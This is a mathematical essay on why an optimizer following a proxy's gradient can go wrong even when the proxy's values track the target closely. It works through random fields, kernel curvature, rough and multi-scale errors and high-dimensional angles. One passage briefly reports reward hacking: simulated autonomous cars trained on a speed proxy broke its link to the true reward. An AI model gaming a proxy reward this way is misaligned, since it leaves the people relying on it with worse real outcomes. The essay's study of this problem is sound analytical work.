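# Correlation length of proxy error and why gradients decorrelate faster than values

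## Proxies, targets and errors as random functions

A proxy is a quantity that someone optimizes because the quantity they care about, the target, is too costly, too slow or too ill-defined to optimize directly. Many optimizers take small steps uphill, so their progress depends more on the proxy's slope than on its value, although people usually judge a proxy by how closely its values follow the target's. A proxy can have almost the same values as the target everywhere and still slope in an unrelated direction. Whether it does depends largely on the correlation length of its error, which is the distance over which the error stays roughly the same.

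A height map of hilly country can have accurate heights but misleading slopes. Suppose the hills rise and fall by about 100 m over about 1 km, and the map's heights are off by about 1 m, with an error that changes over about 2 m. The true height of the map's highest spot will be within a few metres of the real summit's height. But the hills have a typical slope of 100 m in 1,000 m, or 0.1, while the error has a typical slope of 1 m in 2 m, or 0.5. A walker in fog who always steps in the direction that is steepest uphill on the map will mostly follow the error, and will stop on a small bump that does not exist. The error's slope depends on the distance over which it varies as well as its size. An error of 1 m that varied over 1 km would add a slope of only 0.001, which is too small for the walker to notice.

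In *Quantifying DEM Uncertainty and its Effect on Topographic Parameters*, Wechsler and Kroll (2006) took a height map of a watershed in North Carolina with 30 m cells and a stated error of 2 m. They generated random error surfaces, added each one to the map and recalculated the slopes. Heights changed by 0.2 percent on average and slopes by 5 to 8 percent. Part of that contrast arises because the height percentage is relative to height above sea level, and it would be larger relative to the relief of the watershed. Stronger evidence is that the slope error changed with the amount of smoothing while the height error stayed at 2 m. The standard deviation of the slope error was 2.1 percentage points of slope when Wechsler and Kroll smoothed the random error over 270 m, and 3.3 points when they smoothed it over 90 m (three cells). With no smoothing it was 2.8 points, because the slope formula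 averages neighbouring cells before it takes a difference, which cancels part of an error that changes at every cell.

*Machine-learned global glacier ice volumes* (2025) calculates the slope at a location from the heights of two points, one 50 m to each side. It assumes an error of 4 m in each height, which gives a slope error of √(4² + 4²)/100, or 0.056. This formula treats the two errors as uncorrelated. If the points were so close together that they shared the same error, it would cancel when one height was subtracted from the other. The effect of height error on slope therefore depends on both the size of the error and how it is correlated from place to place.

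### Target, proxy and error field

Write V(x) for the target, the function one wants to be high. The point x can be a place on a map, the settings of a machine or a molecule coded as a list of numbers; in general it has n coordinates. The proxy U(x) is the function that the optimizer works on in place of V. The error field W(x) is the difference between them, so that

U(x) = V(x) + W(x).

Any proxy fits this form, because W is defined as U − V. We make assumptions only when we claim something further about W.

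OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a common reason for using a proxy. People have to check a language model's answer carefully to find out whether it is helpful or accurate, so the company trains a second model to predict their preferences. A similar problem in engineering is offline optimization, where the designer has a table of past designs with their measured scores and cannot run new experiments. The usual approach is to fit a surrogate, a model of the score as a function of the design, and then search for the design with the highest predicted score. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2025) describes a procedure in which the surrogate's parameters stay fixed after fitting, so the search runs on a fixed function.

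Because the surrogate is frozen, its error W is the same every time it is evaluated at the same x, and averaging repeated readings there does not reduce it. Ordinary measurement noise behaves differently. A noisy thermometer makes a fresh error at each reading, so averaging many readings at one spot removes the noise, and one lucky reading gives that spot no lasting advantage. W is a fixed function with its own peaks, valleys and slopes, and a method that climbs U climbs the sum of the target and W.

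In *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe how, in practice, optimizers drift towards designs that the surrogate overrates. They worry mainly about designs far from the data, where a surrogate can be wildly wrong. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) also locates the difficulty there. The map of the hills illustrates a different danger, because its error is small everywhere, including at every point that a surveyor might check.

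### Random fields, kernels and correlation length

People who use a proxy don't know W exactly, because if they did, they could subtract it. But they may know its general character, for example that it is about 1 m in size and varies over about 2 m. Random fields are the standard way to reason from that kind of knowledge. A random field is a whole function drawn at random. Spodarev (2009), in *Random Fields I*, calls the function produced by one draw a realization. The optimizer works with a single realization, which stays fixed during optimization. The probabilities describe which function might have been drawn.

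To make this tractable, one usually assumes that the field is stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same everywhere. For errors in height maps, *Spatial statistics for error analysis*, part of the manual for the xDEM software library, lists three conditions. The mean is constant, the variance is constant, and the covariance between the errors at two points depends only on the distance between them. Strictly, the last condition also assumes isotropy, meaning that direction makes no difference. The manual also warns that real height errors generally break the conditions on variance and covariance, for instance because errors are larger on steep ground. Stationarity is therefore an idealization that users of the theory ought to check.

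For a stationary field a single function carries the information about how values at different points vary together. This is the covariance kernel,

K(h) = Cov(W(x), W(x + h)),

the covariance of the values at two points separated by h. At h = 0 it equals the variance σ². If the field is also Gaussian, so that its values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution, then the mean and the kernel fix its probability law completely, as Spodarev (2024), in *Spatial Statistics*, notes. The means here are zero throughout, which leaves the kernel.

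The kernel in most of the examples below is the squared exponential,

K(h) = σ² exp(−h²/2ℓ²).

Its two parameters are the standard deviation σ, which is the typical size of the field at any one point, and the correlation length ℓ. The correlation between two values is 0.61 at a distance of ℓ, 0.14 at 2ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ, so values three or more correlation lengths apart are practically uncorrelated. Along a line, a field with this kernel crosses zero in the upward direction 1/(2πℓ) times per unit of length on average, or about once every 6.3 correlation lengths (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*).

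The squared exponential is convenient but very smooth. Rasmussen and Williams cite the statistician Michael Stein's view that such smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes, and they point out that the kernel's shape near h = 0 determines how smooth a field is and whether it has slopes at all. A single correlation length can also be too simple. *Estimation of Variance and Spatial Correlation Width for Fine-scale Measurement Error* (2018) describes the fine-scale error of a height map with one variance and one width, but according to xDEM's *Uncertainty analysis*, the errors in such maps often have correlation ranges of different orders of magnitude. In xDEM's worked example, errors one kilometre apart still have a correlation of about 15 percent.

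### Correlation at a point, and over which points

The value correlation ρ₀ measures how well the proxy tracks the target:

ρ₀ = Cov(U(x), V(x)) / (σ_U σ_V),

with both functions at the same x. A covariance needs something that varies, and there are two candidates. One can hold x still and imagine drawing the pair of fields again and again. Or one can keep a single pair of fields and scatter the points x evenly over a large region, which is closer to what a person testing a proxy does. For the fields in this account the two give the same answer if the region is large enough. Statisticians call this property ergodicity. *Expected ergodic fluctuations* (2011) adds the practical caution that in a finite region the average over positions still fluctuates from one draw to the next. A region a few correlation lengths across contains only a handful of independent hills, so a correlation measured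 there could come out some way off.

The correlation between a proxy and its target depends on the distribution of points, so that distribution has to be stated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, put a probability distribution on the options before defining the correlation between goal and measure. They note that this distribution can be elaborate, such as one over neural networks after 100,000 steps of training. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy reward as one that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a specified base policy (a reference way of behaving) visits. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under typical human driving, so speed is a reasonable proxy. When they trained the simulated autonomous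 cars to maximize the proxy, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below that of the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

In the example of the hill map, the correlation between map and ground depends on the area sampled. Over the whole district, with hills of 100 m and errors of 1 m, the correlation is 0.99995. Within a plot ten metres across, the ground rises by only about 1 m from one side to the other, no more than the size of the error, and the correlation is roughly 0.3, even though the map and its error are the same. The person who checked the map sampled the whole district, but the walker in fog uses it only within the plot.

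### Two ways of using a proxy

The gradient of a function at a point is the list of its slopes, one for each coordinate. Taken together as an arrow, these slopes point in the direction in which the function rises fastest, and the length of the arrow is the steepness in that direction. Gradient ascent starts somewhere and repeats one move. In the form that Yang and colleagues give for offline optimization, with U for the surrogate, it is

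x_{t+1} = x_t + η ∇U(x_t),

where ∇U is the gradient and η sets the step size. The value of U does not appear in this rule. One could add a thousand to U everywhere and the path would be exactly the same.

A cruder method is to draw many points from some distribution, read U at each and keep the point with the highest reading. This method doesn't use the slope. An error of 1 m can change the order of two points on the map only if their true heights differ by a few metres at most, whether the error varies over 2 m or over 200 m. The distance matters for gradient ascent, because the error's slope is 0.5 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. Researchers argued in 2019 over whether gradient descent on a proxy leads to worse results on the target than sampling does, and the two methods do use different information about the same function.

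A local optimizer improves a point by small moves, guided by the slope or by nearby values. Gradient ascent is one example. Another is an evolutionary algorithm that makes small random changes to a design and keeps the improvements. This algorithm doesn't calculate a gradient, but it compares neighbouring values of U, so an error that varies over short distances can mislead it too.

### The running example

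All the calculations that follow use the same set of numbers. The target and error are independent, stationary and isotropic Gaussian fields with mean zero and squared-exponential kernels.

| | Target V | Error field W |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation σ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Correlation length ℓ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Upward zero crossings per unit length | 0.16 | 16 |

The error W is a tenth of the size of the target V (amplitude ratio ε = σ_W/σ_V = 0.1) and varies over a hundredth of the distance (scale ratio s = ℓ_V/ℓ_W = 100). On a graph ten units wide, U would look like V drawn with a slightly thick line.

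With an independent error, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang show, the value correlation depends on the amplitude ratio alone:

ρ₀ = 1/√(1 + ε²) = 1/√1.01 = 0.995.

The formula does not include the correlation length, so a test of values over a large enough region would give the same 0.995 whether the error varies over a hundredth of a unit or over a hundred units.

Independence is a simplifying assumption, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang say of their own model. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops it and lets goal and discrepancy have any joint normal distribution. The assumption hardly affects the value correlation when the error is this small. If V and W have correlation c at each point, then ρ₀ = (1 + εc)/√(1 + 2εc + ε²), and with ε = 0.1 its minimum over all c is 0.99499.

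So U is a very good proxy for V by almost any usual test. But dividing size by distance, as we did for the hills, gives a rough typical slope of 1 for V and 10 for W. If the values of U and V have a correlation of 0.995, how closely do their gradients agree, and how much does an optimizer increase V by following the gradient of U?

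## How the curvature of a kernel fixes the correlation between gradients

In the running example, the gradients of U and V have a correlation of 0.0995, while their values have a correlation of 0.995. In one dimension, the proxy's slope therefore has the same sign as the target's at about 53 percent of points, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance.

Two sine waves show the cause without any probability. Let the target be V(x) = sin x and the error W(x) = 0.1 sin 100x, so that the error is again a tenth of the size of the target and varies over a hundredth of the distance. Differentiation multiplies a wave's height by its angular frequency in radians per unit of length, which is 1 for the target and 100 for the error, so the slopes are V′(x) = cos x and W′(x) = 10 cos 100x. Over a long stretch of x, V and W have variances of 0.5 and 0.005, while their slopes have variances of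 0.5 and 50. The target therefore accounts for 99 percent of the variance of the proxy's values but only 1 percent of the variance of its slopes.

A random field is a mixture of many waves, and its covariance kernel determines how much of the variance lies at each wavelength. The kernel therefore determines how steep the field is.

### From the kernel to the slopes

Take two points a distance h apart. The difference between the error's values there has variance K(0) + K(0) − 2K(h), and dividing the difference by h gives the average slope between the points. So

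Var[(W(x + h) − W(x))/h] = 2[K(0) − K(h)]/h².

When the points are far enough apart for K(h) to be zero, this equals 2σ²/h². Its square root, √2σ/h, is the formula used in the glacier calculation.

As h shrinks, the top and bottom of the fraction both go to zero. A kernel is symmetric, K(h) = K(−h), so if it is smooth it must be flat at h = 0, and close to zero it is approximately K(0) + ½K″(0)h². Substituting this makes h² cancel and leaves

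Var[W′(x)] = −K″(0).

The kernel has its maximum at zero, so K″(0) is negative and the variance of the slope, −K″(0), is positive. This variance is the kernel curvature at zero. If the kernel falls steeply from its peak, values a short distance apart differ a lot, so the field must be steep. For W in the running example, the average slope between two points has a standard deviation of 1.4 when they are 0.1 apart, 8.9 when they are 0.01 apart, and 9.99 when they are 0.001 apart. The standard deviation approaches 10 as the distance shrinks to zero.

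The covariance between slopes at two different points comes from the same kind of calculation. Ostwald, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *Random field theory-based p-values*, a review of the statistics behind a brain-imaging package, write it out line by line. They express the slope at x as the limit of [W(x + a) − W(x)]/a and the slope at y as the limit of [W(y + b) − W(y)]/b. The mean is zero, so the covariance of the slopes is the expected value of their product. With C(x, y) for the covariance of the values at x and y, that product has the expected value

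[C(x + a, y + b) − C(x + a, y) − C(x, y + b) + C(x, y)]/(ab).

Letting b go to zero turns the four terms into a difference between two derivatives with respect to y, and letting a go to zero then gives ∂²C/∂x∂y. Rasmussen and Williams state the same formula for the slope along any one coordinate. For a stationary field C(x, y) = K(y − x), and differentiating with respect to x brings in a factor of −1. Hence

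Cov[W′(x), W′(x + h)] = −K″(h),

which agrees with the earlier result at h = 0.

This calculation assumes that the limits exist. For a stationary field, they do if the kernel is twice differentiable at zero. *On the Local Structure and Approximation Stability of Block Isotropic Gaussian Fields* (2025) states the general form of this condition. The slope then exists in the mean-square sense, meaning the expected squared gap between the slope and [W(x + h) − W(x)]/h goes to zero with h. A kernel with a corner at h = 0 fails the condition, and a field with such a kernel has no slopes.

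For the squared-exponential kernel, differentiating twice gives K″(h) = (h²/ℓ⁴ − 1/ℓ²)K(h), so the slope variance is

−K″(0) = σ²/ℓ².

The standard deviation of the slope is σ/ℓ, which confirms the rule used for the hills, size divided by distance. It is 1 for V and 10 for W. Ostwald and colleagues get a slope variance of 2/ℓ² for a field of variance 1, because they write the kernel as exp(−h²/ℓ²), which makes their ℓ √2 times larger for the same field. Anyone taking a correlation length from a paper or software package should check which convention it uses.

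The formula for K″(h) also shows how quickly a field's slope changes with distance. Values one correlation length apart have a correlation of 0.61, but slopes the same distance apart are uncorrelated. At 1.7 correlation lengths, the correlation between slopes is −0.45, because a rise is usually followed by a fall.

The slope variance can also be calculated from the field's frequencies. In *Applications of Random Fields and Geometry*, Adler, Taylor and Worsley (2015) write the covariance of a stationary field as a sum of cosines, cos(ωh), each weighted by the field's variance at angular frequency ω. Differentiating cos(ωh) twice and setting h = 0 gives −ω². The slope variance is therefore the sum of the same weights, each multiplied by ω², which they call the second spectral moment. For the squared exponential, the weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/ℓ, so the average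 of ω² is 1/ℓ² and the slope variance is again σ²/ℓ².

The sum weighted by ω² can also be infinite. *Radial Covariance Functions Motivated by Spatial Random Field Models with Local Interactions* (2014) describes a family of fields that have finite variance but, in two dimensions, no well-defined slopes. Their weights at high frequencies fall off almost fast enough to keep the sum finite, but it grows logarithmically without limit as higher frequencies are included.

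One can also estimate the size of the slope without differentiating, by counting zero crossings on a plot of the error. Rasmussen and Williams give the average number of upward zero crossings per unit of length for any Gaussian field with mean zero as √(−K″(0)/K(0))/(2π), so multiplying this number by 2π and by the field's standard deviation gives the standard deviation of its slope. W has a standard deviation of 0.1 and crosses zero upwards about 16 times per unit, so the standard deviation of its slope is about 2π × 16 × 0.1, or about 10.

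### The correlation between the gradients

With V and W independent, the value correlation takes two steps. The covariance of U = V + W with V is σ_V², because W contributes nothing to it. The variance of U is σ_V² + σ_W². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

ρ₀ = σ_V²/(σ_V √(σ_V² + σ_W²)) = 1/√(1 + ε²).

Differentiation is linear, so U′ = V′ + W′, and the slopes of two independent fields are also independent. The same two steps therefore apply to the slopes, with −K″(0) in place of each variance:

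ρ₁ = 1/√(1 + K_W″(0)/K_V″(0)).

For squared-exponential kernels the ratio of slope variances is (σ_W²/ℓ_W²)/(σ_V²/ℓ_V²), which is ε²s². So

ρ₁ = 1/√(1 + ε²s²).

The quantity 1/ρ² − 1 is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the target. It equals ε² for values and ε²s² for slopes, which gives a direct relation between the two correlations:

1/ρ₁² − 1 = s²(1/ρ₀² − 1).

The relation holds for any two kernels of the same shape, K_V(h) = σ_V² k(h/ℓ_V) and K_W(h) = σ_W² k(h/ℓ_W), because the curvature of k at zero multiplies both slope variances and cancels in their ratio. In the running example, 1/ρ₀² − 1 = 0.01. Multiplying by s² = 10,000 gives 100, so ρ₁ = 1/√101 ≈ 0.0995.

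The error has size ε = 0.1 in every row of the table, and the rows differ only in the distance over which the error varies. The last column applies to Gaussian fields on a line, where the two slopes have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ₁)/π.

| Scale ratio s | Value correlation ρ₀ | Error slope relative to target slope, εs | Gradient correlation ρ₁ | Points where the slopes have the same sign |
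|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.707 | 75% |
| 30 | 0.995 | 3 | 0.316 | 60% |
| 100 | 0.995 | 10 | 0.0995 | 53% |

The proxy's gradient begins to differ substantially from the target's when s reaches 1/ε, the point at which the error is as steep as the target. On the hill map, ε is 0.01 and s is 500, so the correlation is 0.99995 for heights and 0.20 for slopes. If an error of 1 m varied over 1 km, both correlations would be 0.99995.

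A high correlation between values is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of s. If s is 100, raising ρ₀ from 0.99 to 0.999 raises ρ₁ only from 0.07 to 0.22. A gradient correlation of 0.9 would need a value correlation of 0.99999, which means an error about half a percent of the size of the target.

When s is below 1, the effect reverses. If the error is as large as the target (ε = 1) but varies over ten times the distance (s = 0.1), the value correlation is 0.707 and the gradient correlation is 0.995. In the extreme case, the error is constant and leaves the gradient unchanged. A proxy that predicts values poorly may therefore still give good gradients.

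In this model, using the proxy only where its value is known to be right doesn't avoid the problem. Adler and colleagues show that the value and the slope of a stationary field at the same point are uncorrelated, and that they are independent if the field is Gaussian. The variance is the same everywhere, so its derivative with respect to x, which is 2Cov[W(x), W′(x)], must be zero. In the running example, the gradient correlation is 0.0995 even among the points where W is exactly zero. A surveyor who confirms a map's height at one spot learns nothing about whether its slope there is right. To check the slope, the surveyor would have to compare heights at points closer together than the correlation length of the error.

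### Higher derivatives

Each further differentiation multiplies every wave by its angular frequency once more. The m-th derivative of a field along one coordinate has variance (−1)^m K^(2m)(0), where K^(2m) is the 2m-th derivative of the kernel. This is a special case of a formula that Adler and colleagues give for derivatives of any order. For the squared exponential the variance is σ²/ℓ² for the first derivative, 3σ²/ℓ⁴ for the second and 15σ²/ℓ⁶ for the third. The factors 3 and 15 appear for both the target and the error, so they cancel, and the correlation between the m-th derivatives of U and V is

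ρ_m = 1/√(1 + ε²s^(2m)).

With ε = 0.1 and s = 10, the correlation is 0.995 between values, 0.707 between gradients, 0.0995 between second derivatives and 0.01 between third derivatives. At s = 100, as in the running example, the correlation between second derivatives is 0.001.

Estimating second derivatives from a proxy therefore requires a smoother error than estimating only gradients. Second derivatives determine whether a flat point is a peak, a valley or a saddle, and Newton's method uses them to compute its steps. At s = 10, the proxy's gradient is still close enough to the target's to be useful, but the proxy's curvature comes almost entirely from the error.

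### Many dimensions

So far the slopes have been along a line. In n dimensions the gradient has n components, and ρ₁ is the correlation between matching components of ∇U and ∇V. Adler and colleagues show that for an isotropic field, the components of the gradient at a point have the same variance and are uncorrelated. The formula for ρ₁ therefore applies to every component and does not contain n.

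The usual measure of agreement between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. It equals the sum of the products of matching components, divided by the product of the two lengths. If n is large, the sum of products and the squared lengths each include many terms, so they are close to their expected values. The cosine is then close to the covariance of matching components divided by the product of their standard deviations, which is ρ₁.

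For isotropic Gaussian fields, the gradients of U and V at a point are two lists of n numbers in which matching entries are Gaussian pairs with correlation ρ₁. In *Node Similarities under Random Projections*, Tadić, Becker and Neville (2024) prove that for large n the cosine between two such lists is approximately normal, with mean ρ₁ and standard deviation (1 − ρ₁²)/√n. They were studying how to compress the rows of a large matrix that describes a network by multiplying each row by q random Gaussian vectors. This turns two rows with cosine c into lists of the same kind, with q in place of n and c in place of ρ₁. *Concentration inequalities for the sample correlation coefficient* (2024) gives almost the same spread, from a result Harold Hotelling published in 1953, for the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is the cosine after subtracting the mean from each list.

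For the running example, with ρ₁ = 0.0995 throughout, the effect of dimension is as follows.

| Number of coordinates n | Standard deviation of the cosine | Points where the proxy's gradient leads downhill on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 38% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | practically none |

On a line, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients can only be 1 or −1, so the proxy's gradient points either in the same direction as the target's or in the opposite one. In 10,000 dimensions the angle is close to 84 degrees almost everywhere, so a very small step along the proxy's gradient nearly always raises the target, but by only about a tenth as much as an equally long step along the target's own gradient.

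An angle of 84 degrees, which is a cosine of about 0.1, is close to the 90 degrees expected between unrelated directions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the exact distribution of the cosine between two random directions in m dimensions, which has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m, or 0.036 for m = 768. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds the same scale of 1/√m without assuming a normal distribution, for vectors with independent components of mean zero and finite fourth moments. In 100 dimensions a cosine of 0.1 is one standard deviation from zero, so one pair of gradients is not enough to tell whether the proxy and the target are related. In 10,000 dimensions the same cosine is ten standard deviations from zero, so the relation is clear even though the angle is still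 84 degrees.

The size and correlation length of the error W determine the angle between the gradients of the proxy U and its target V, while a high dimension makes that angle predictable. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the independent gradients ∇V and ∇W are too. Since ∇U is their sum, the three gradients form a nearly right-angled triangle, and the angle between ∇U and ∇V depends on how long ∇W is compared with ∇V. Both lengths grow in proportion to √n, so their ratio stays the same. In 10,000 dimensions ∇V has a length of about 100 and ∇W a length of about 1,000, which gives a ratio of εs = 10, as in one dimension. With s = 1 the ratio would be 0.1, and the cosine of the angle between ∇U and ∇V would be 0.995 at practically every point, with a standard deviation of 0.0001.

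The triangle also gives the relation between ρ₀ and ρ₁ a simpler form. If θ₀ and θ₁ are the angles whose cosines are ρ₀ and ρ₁, then

tan θ₁ = s tan θ₀.

In the running example, the angle for values is 5.7 degrees, and its tangent is 0.1. Multiplying the tangent by 100 gives 10, the tangent of 84.3 degrees.

Within a region much smaller than the error's correlation length, U and V are both nearly linear. If the test points lie evenly in all directions around the centre, the correlation between their values is then the cosine of the angle between their gradients. On the hill map, the correlation had already fallen to roughly 0.3 in a plot ten metres across. In a plot of a few centimetres it would equal the cosine at that spot, which could be anywhere between −1 and 1, since a map has only two dimensions.

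Benning (2025), in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization*, proves a related result about whole runs of an optimizer. On the random functions he studies, the progress of a broad class of gradient-based methods approaches a fixed sequence as the dimension grows, so runs on separately drawn functions look almost the same. The optimizer in his theorem works directly on the function it is supposed to improve, with no proxy, but the underlying reason is similar. Sums over many components settle near their expected values.

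This predictability requires many components to contribute. Suppose that V has the same correlation length along all of 100 coordinates, and that W has s = 1 along 99 of them and s = 100 along the last. With ε = 0.1, the error's slope has a variance of 0.01 along each of the 99 coordinates and 100 along the last, so the last component determines almost the whole length of ∇W. Where that component is small in magnitude, the proxy's gradient is nearly right, and where it is large, the proxy's gradient points mostly along the last coordinate. The cosine is roughly 1/√(1 + z²), where z is standard normal. It is above 0.83 at half of the points and below 0.52 at about a tenth of them.

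### What depends on Gaussian fields

The formulas for ρ₀, ρ₁ and ρ_m use only variances and covariances, so they do not require Gaussian fields. *Some Theory for the Analysis of Random Fields* gives the conditions for mean-square slopes in terms of the covariance alone, for any field with finite variance. V and W need not be independent either, as long as the value of V at each point is uncorrelated with the value of W at every point. The two sine waves, for example, are far from Gaussian, but over a long stretch of x they give exactly the correlations 0.995 and 0.0995.

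The percentages of points with the right sign and the spread of the cosine depend on the Gaussian assumption. So does the claim that the error's value at a point carries no information about its slope there, since for other fields the two can be uncorrelated without being independent.

These differences can be large. Suppose the error is zero along 99 percent of a line, and in scattered patches covering the other 1 percent it has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation length of 0.01. Apart from small effects at the edges of the patches, its variance over the whole line is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and its slope variance is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. W has the same two variances in the running example, so ρ₀ is again 0.995 and ρ₁ 0.0995, even though the proxy's slope is now exactly right at 99 percent of points.

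Gradient correlation depends on squared slopes, so it can be low either because the error is steep everywhere or because it is extremely steep in a few places. One can tell these cases apart by calculating both gradients at a sample of points and checking the cosine between them at each point as well as the overall correlation.

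## Rough kernels, mixed scales and errors that depend on the target

Two errors can have the same size and correlation length and still differ tenfold in steepness. The slope variance is −K″(0), so it depends on the kernel's curvature at its peak, whereas the correlation length describes the distance over which the kernel falls to roughly half its height. For a given error size, the correlation length determines the slope variance if the kernel is a squared exponential, but not for most other kernels.

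### Matérn and exponential kernels

The Matérn kernel is a common alternative to the squared exponential in spatial statistics. It has a second parameter, ν, which controls how smooth the field is. At ν = 3/2 the kernel is σ²(1 + √3h/ℓ)exp(−√3h/ℓ), and as ν grows without limit it becomes the squared exponential. Cheng (2023), in *Smooth Matérn Gaussian Random Fields*, expands the kernel near h = 0:

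K(h) ≈ σ²[1 − νh²/(2(ν − 1)ℓ²)].

Differentiating twice gives the slope variance,

−K″(0) = σ²ν/((ν − 1)ℓ²).

Cheng assumes ν > 2 so that second derivatives also exist, but this formula holds for every ν above 1. As ν falls to 1, the slope variance grows without limit.

The table uses the target from the running example. The error is a tenth of the target's size and has the same correlation length, so both correlations would be 0.995 with a squared-exponential error.

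| Smoothness ν of the error | Correlation of the error's values at distance ℓ | Slope variance, in units of σ²/ℓ² | Gradient correlation ρ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (squared exponential) | 0.61 | 1 | 0.995 |
| 5/2 | 0.52 | 1.67 | 0.992 |
| 3/2 | 0.48 | 3 | 0.985 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 11 | 0.949 |
| 1.01 | 0.45 | 101 | 0.705 |

The value correlation is 0.995 in every row. Between the last two rows the kernel hardly changes at distance ℓ, but the slope variance grows ninefold.

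In the extreme case in the last row, half of the slope variance comes from waves with angular frequencies above about 10¹⁵/ℓ, which no measurement could detect. An optimizer that compares U at two points a distance h apart uses the average slope between them, which has variance 2[K(0) − K(h)]/h². At ν = 1.01 and h = ℓ/100, this variance is about 9σ²/ℓ², far below its limit of 101σ²/ℓ² as h → 0.

At ν = 1/2 the Matérn kernel becomes the exponential kernel, σ² exp(−h/ℓ), which has a corner at h = 0. A field with this kernel is continuous but has no slope anywhere. Rasmussen and Williams note that if such a field is zero at some point, it almost surely has infinitely many more zeros in any interval after it, however short. Counting zero crossings on a plot therefore can't estimate the field's steepness, since a finer plot would always show more of them. The variance of the average slope between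 two points a distance h apart is about 2σ²/(ℓh), which keeps growing as the points move together. If the error in the table had this kernel, the correlation between the average slopes of U and V would be 0.92 over a distance of 0.1, 0.58 over 0.01 and 0.22 over 0.001.

An optimizer is affected by how steep the error is over the distances at which it compares values, and whether a slope exists in the strict sense can matter very little. The kernel exp(−(h/ℓ)^γ) gives a field with slopes only if γ is exactly 2. With γ = 1.99, the kernel differs from the γ = 2 kernel by less than 0.002 at every distance, and even between points 10⁻¹⁰ℓ apart the field's average slope is typically only 12 percent steeper. These differences are too small to affect a practical optimizer.

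A kernel's values at large separations don't affect the slope variance. Rasmussen and Williams describe the rational quadratic kernel, σ²(1 + h²/(2αℓ²))^(−α), which is a mixture of squared exponentials with different correlation lengths. With α = 1/2, values at points 3ℓ apart have a correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.01 for a squared exponential with the same σ and ℓ. Both kernels give a slope variance of σ²/ℓ².

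### An error with two scales

Suppose the error is the sum of two independent squared-exponential fields. The first has a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation length of 1, the same as the target's. The second has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a correlation length of 0.001. Because the fields are independent, their kernels add, and so do their variances and slope variances.

| | Variance | Slope variance |
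|---|---|---|
| Target V | 1 | 1 |
| Broad part of the error | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Fine part of the error | 0.0001 | 100 |

With only the broad part, the value and gradient correlations would both be 1/√1.09 = 0.958. Adding the fine part leaves the value correlation at 1/√1.0901, still 0.958 to three decimals, but cuts the gradient correlation to 1/√101.09, or about 0.10. The fine part accounts for 99.9 percent of the error's slope variance but only 0.1 percent of its variance.

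Measurements of this error at points 0.05 apart would probably miss the fine part. Neighbouring errors would have a correlation of 0.998, compared with 0.999 for the broad part alone, and a fitted kernel would have a correlation length of about 1. That fit would predict a gradient correlation of 0.958.

Improving the proxy's values could also leave its gradients no better. If its developers removed the whole broad part of the error, the value correlation would rise to 0.99995, but the gradient correlation would stay at 0.10. Removing only the fine part would restore the gradient correlation to 0.958 without visibly changing the value correlation. Such a mixture is realistic, since errors in height maps often have several correlation ranges, according to xDEM's manual.

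### Values and slopes by frequency

A field's power spectrum S(ω) is its variance per unit of angular frequency ω. For an independent error on a line, the two correlations are

1/ρ₀² − 1 = ∫S_W dω / ∫S_V dω

1/ρ₁² − 1 = ∫ω²S_W dω / ∫ω²S_V dω.

The power spectrum of the slope has an extra factor of ω², so a wave a thousand times shorter than another contributes as much to the slope variance with only a millionth of the power.

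Engineers who study rough surfaces have to deal with this weighting. *Quantitative characterization of surface topography using spectral analysis* (Jacobs, Junge and Pastewka, 2016) covers self-affine surfaces, on which bumps carry smaller bumps, which carry still smaller ones. Mountain ranges, fractures and machined parts show this pattern over many scales. The power at frequency q falls off as q^(−2−2H), where H is the Hurst exponent. If H is below 1, the longest waves determine the height variance, but the typical slope grows as q_s^(1−H), where q_s is the highest frequency present. With H = 0.8, extending the roughness to waves 100 times shorter makes the typical slope 2.5 times larger and the typical second derivative 250 times larger, while the typical height hardly changes. A Matérn field with ν = H has the same fall-off in power, which is why it has no well-defined slope when ν is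 below 1.

The measured slope of a self-affine surface therefore depends on the instrument. *Comprehensive topography characterization of polycrystalline diamond coatings* (2021) combines more than 50 measurements of each material, made with styluses, atomic force microscopes and electron microscopes. It concludes that no single typical slope can describe a coating, because the measured value changes with the resolution. Jacobs and colleagues add that two industrial standards calculate slopes with different formulas, and that either formula can smooth the surface or create artificial corners.

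Agreement between a proxy and its target can also be measured at each frequency separately. Kleiber (2015), in *Coherence for Random Fields*, does this with coherence, which is in effect the correlation between two fields at a single frequency. When the error is independent of the target, coherence equals √(S_V/(S_V + S_W)). In the running example on a line, the coherence between U and V is 0.996 at ω = 3, 0.19 at ω = 5 and 0.01 at ω = 6. Frequencies below 3 account for 99.7 percent of the target's variance, so the values agree. But about 99 percent of the proxy's slope variance lies above 6, where the proxy and the target are almost uncorrelated.

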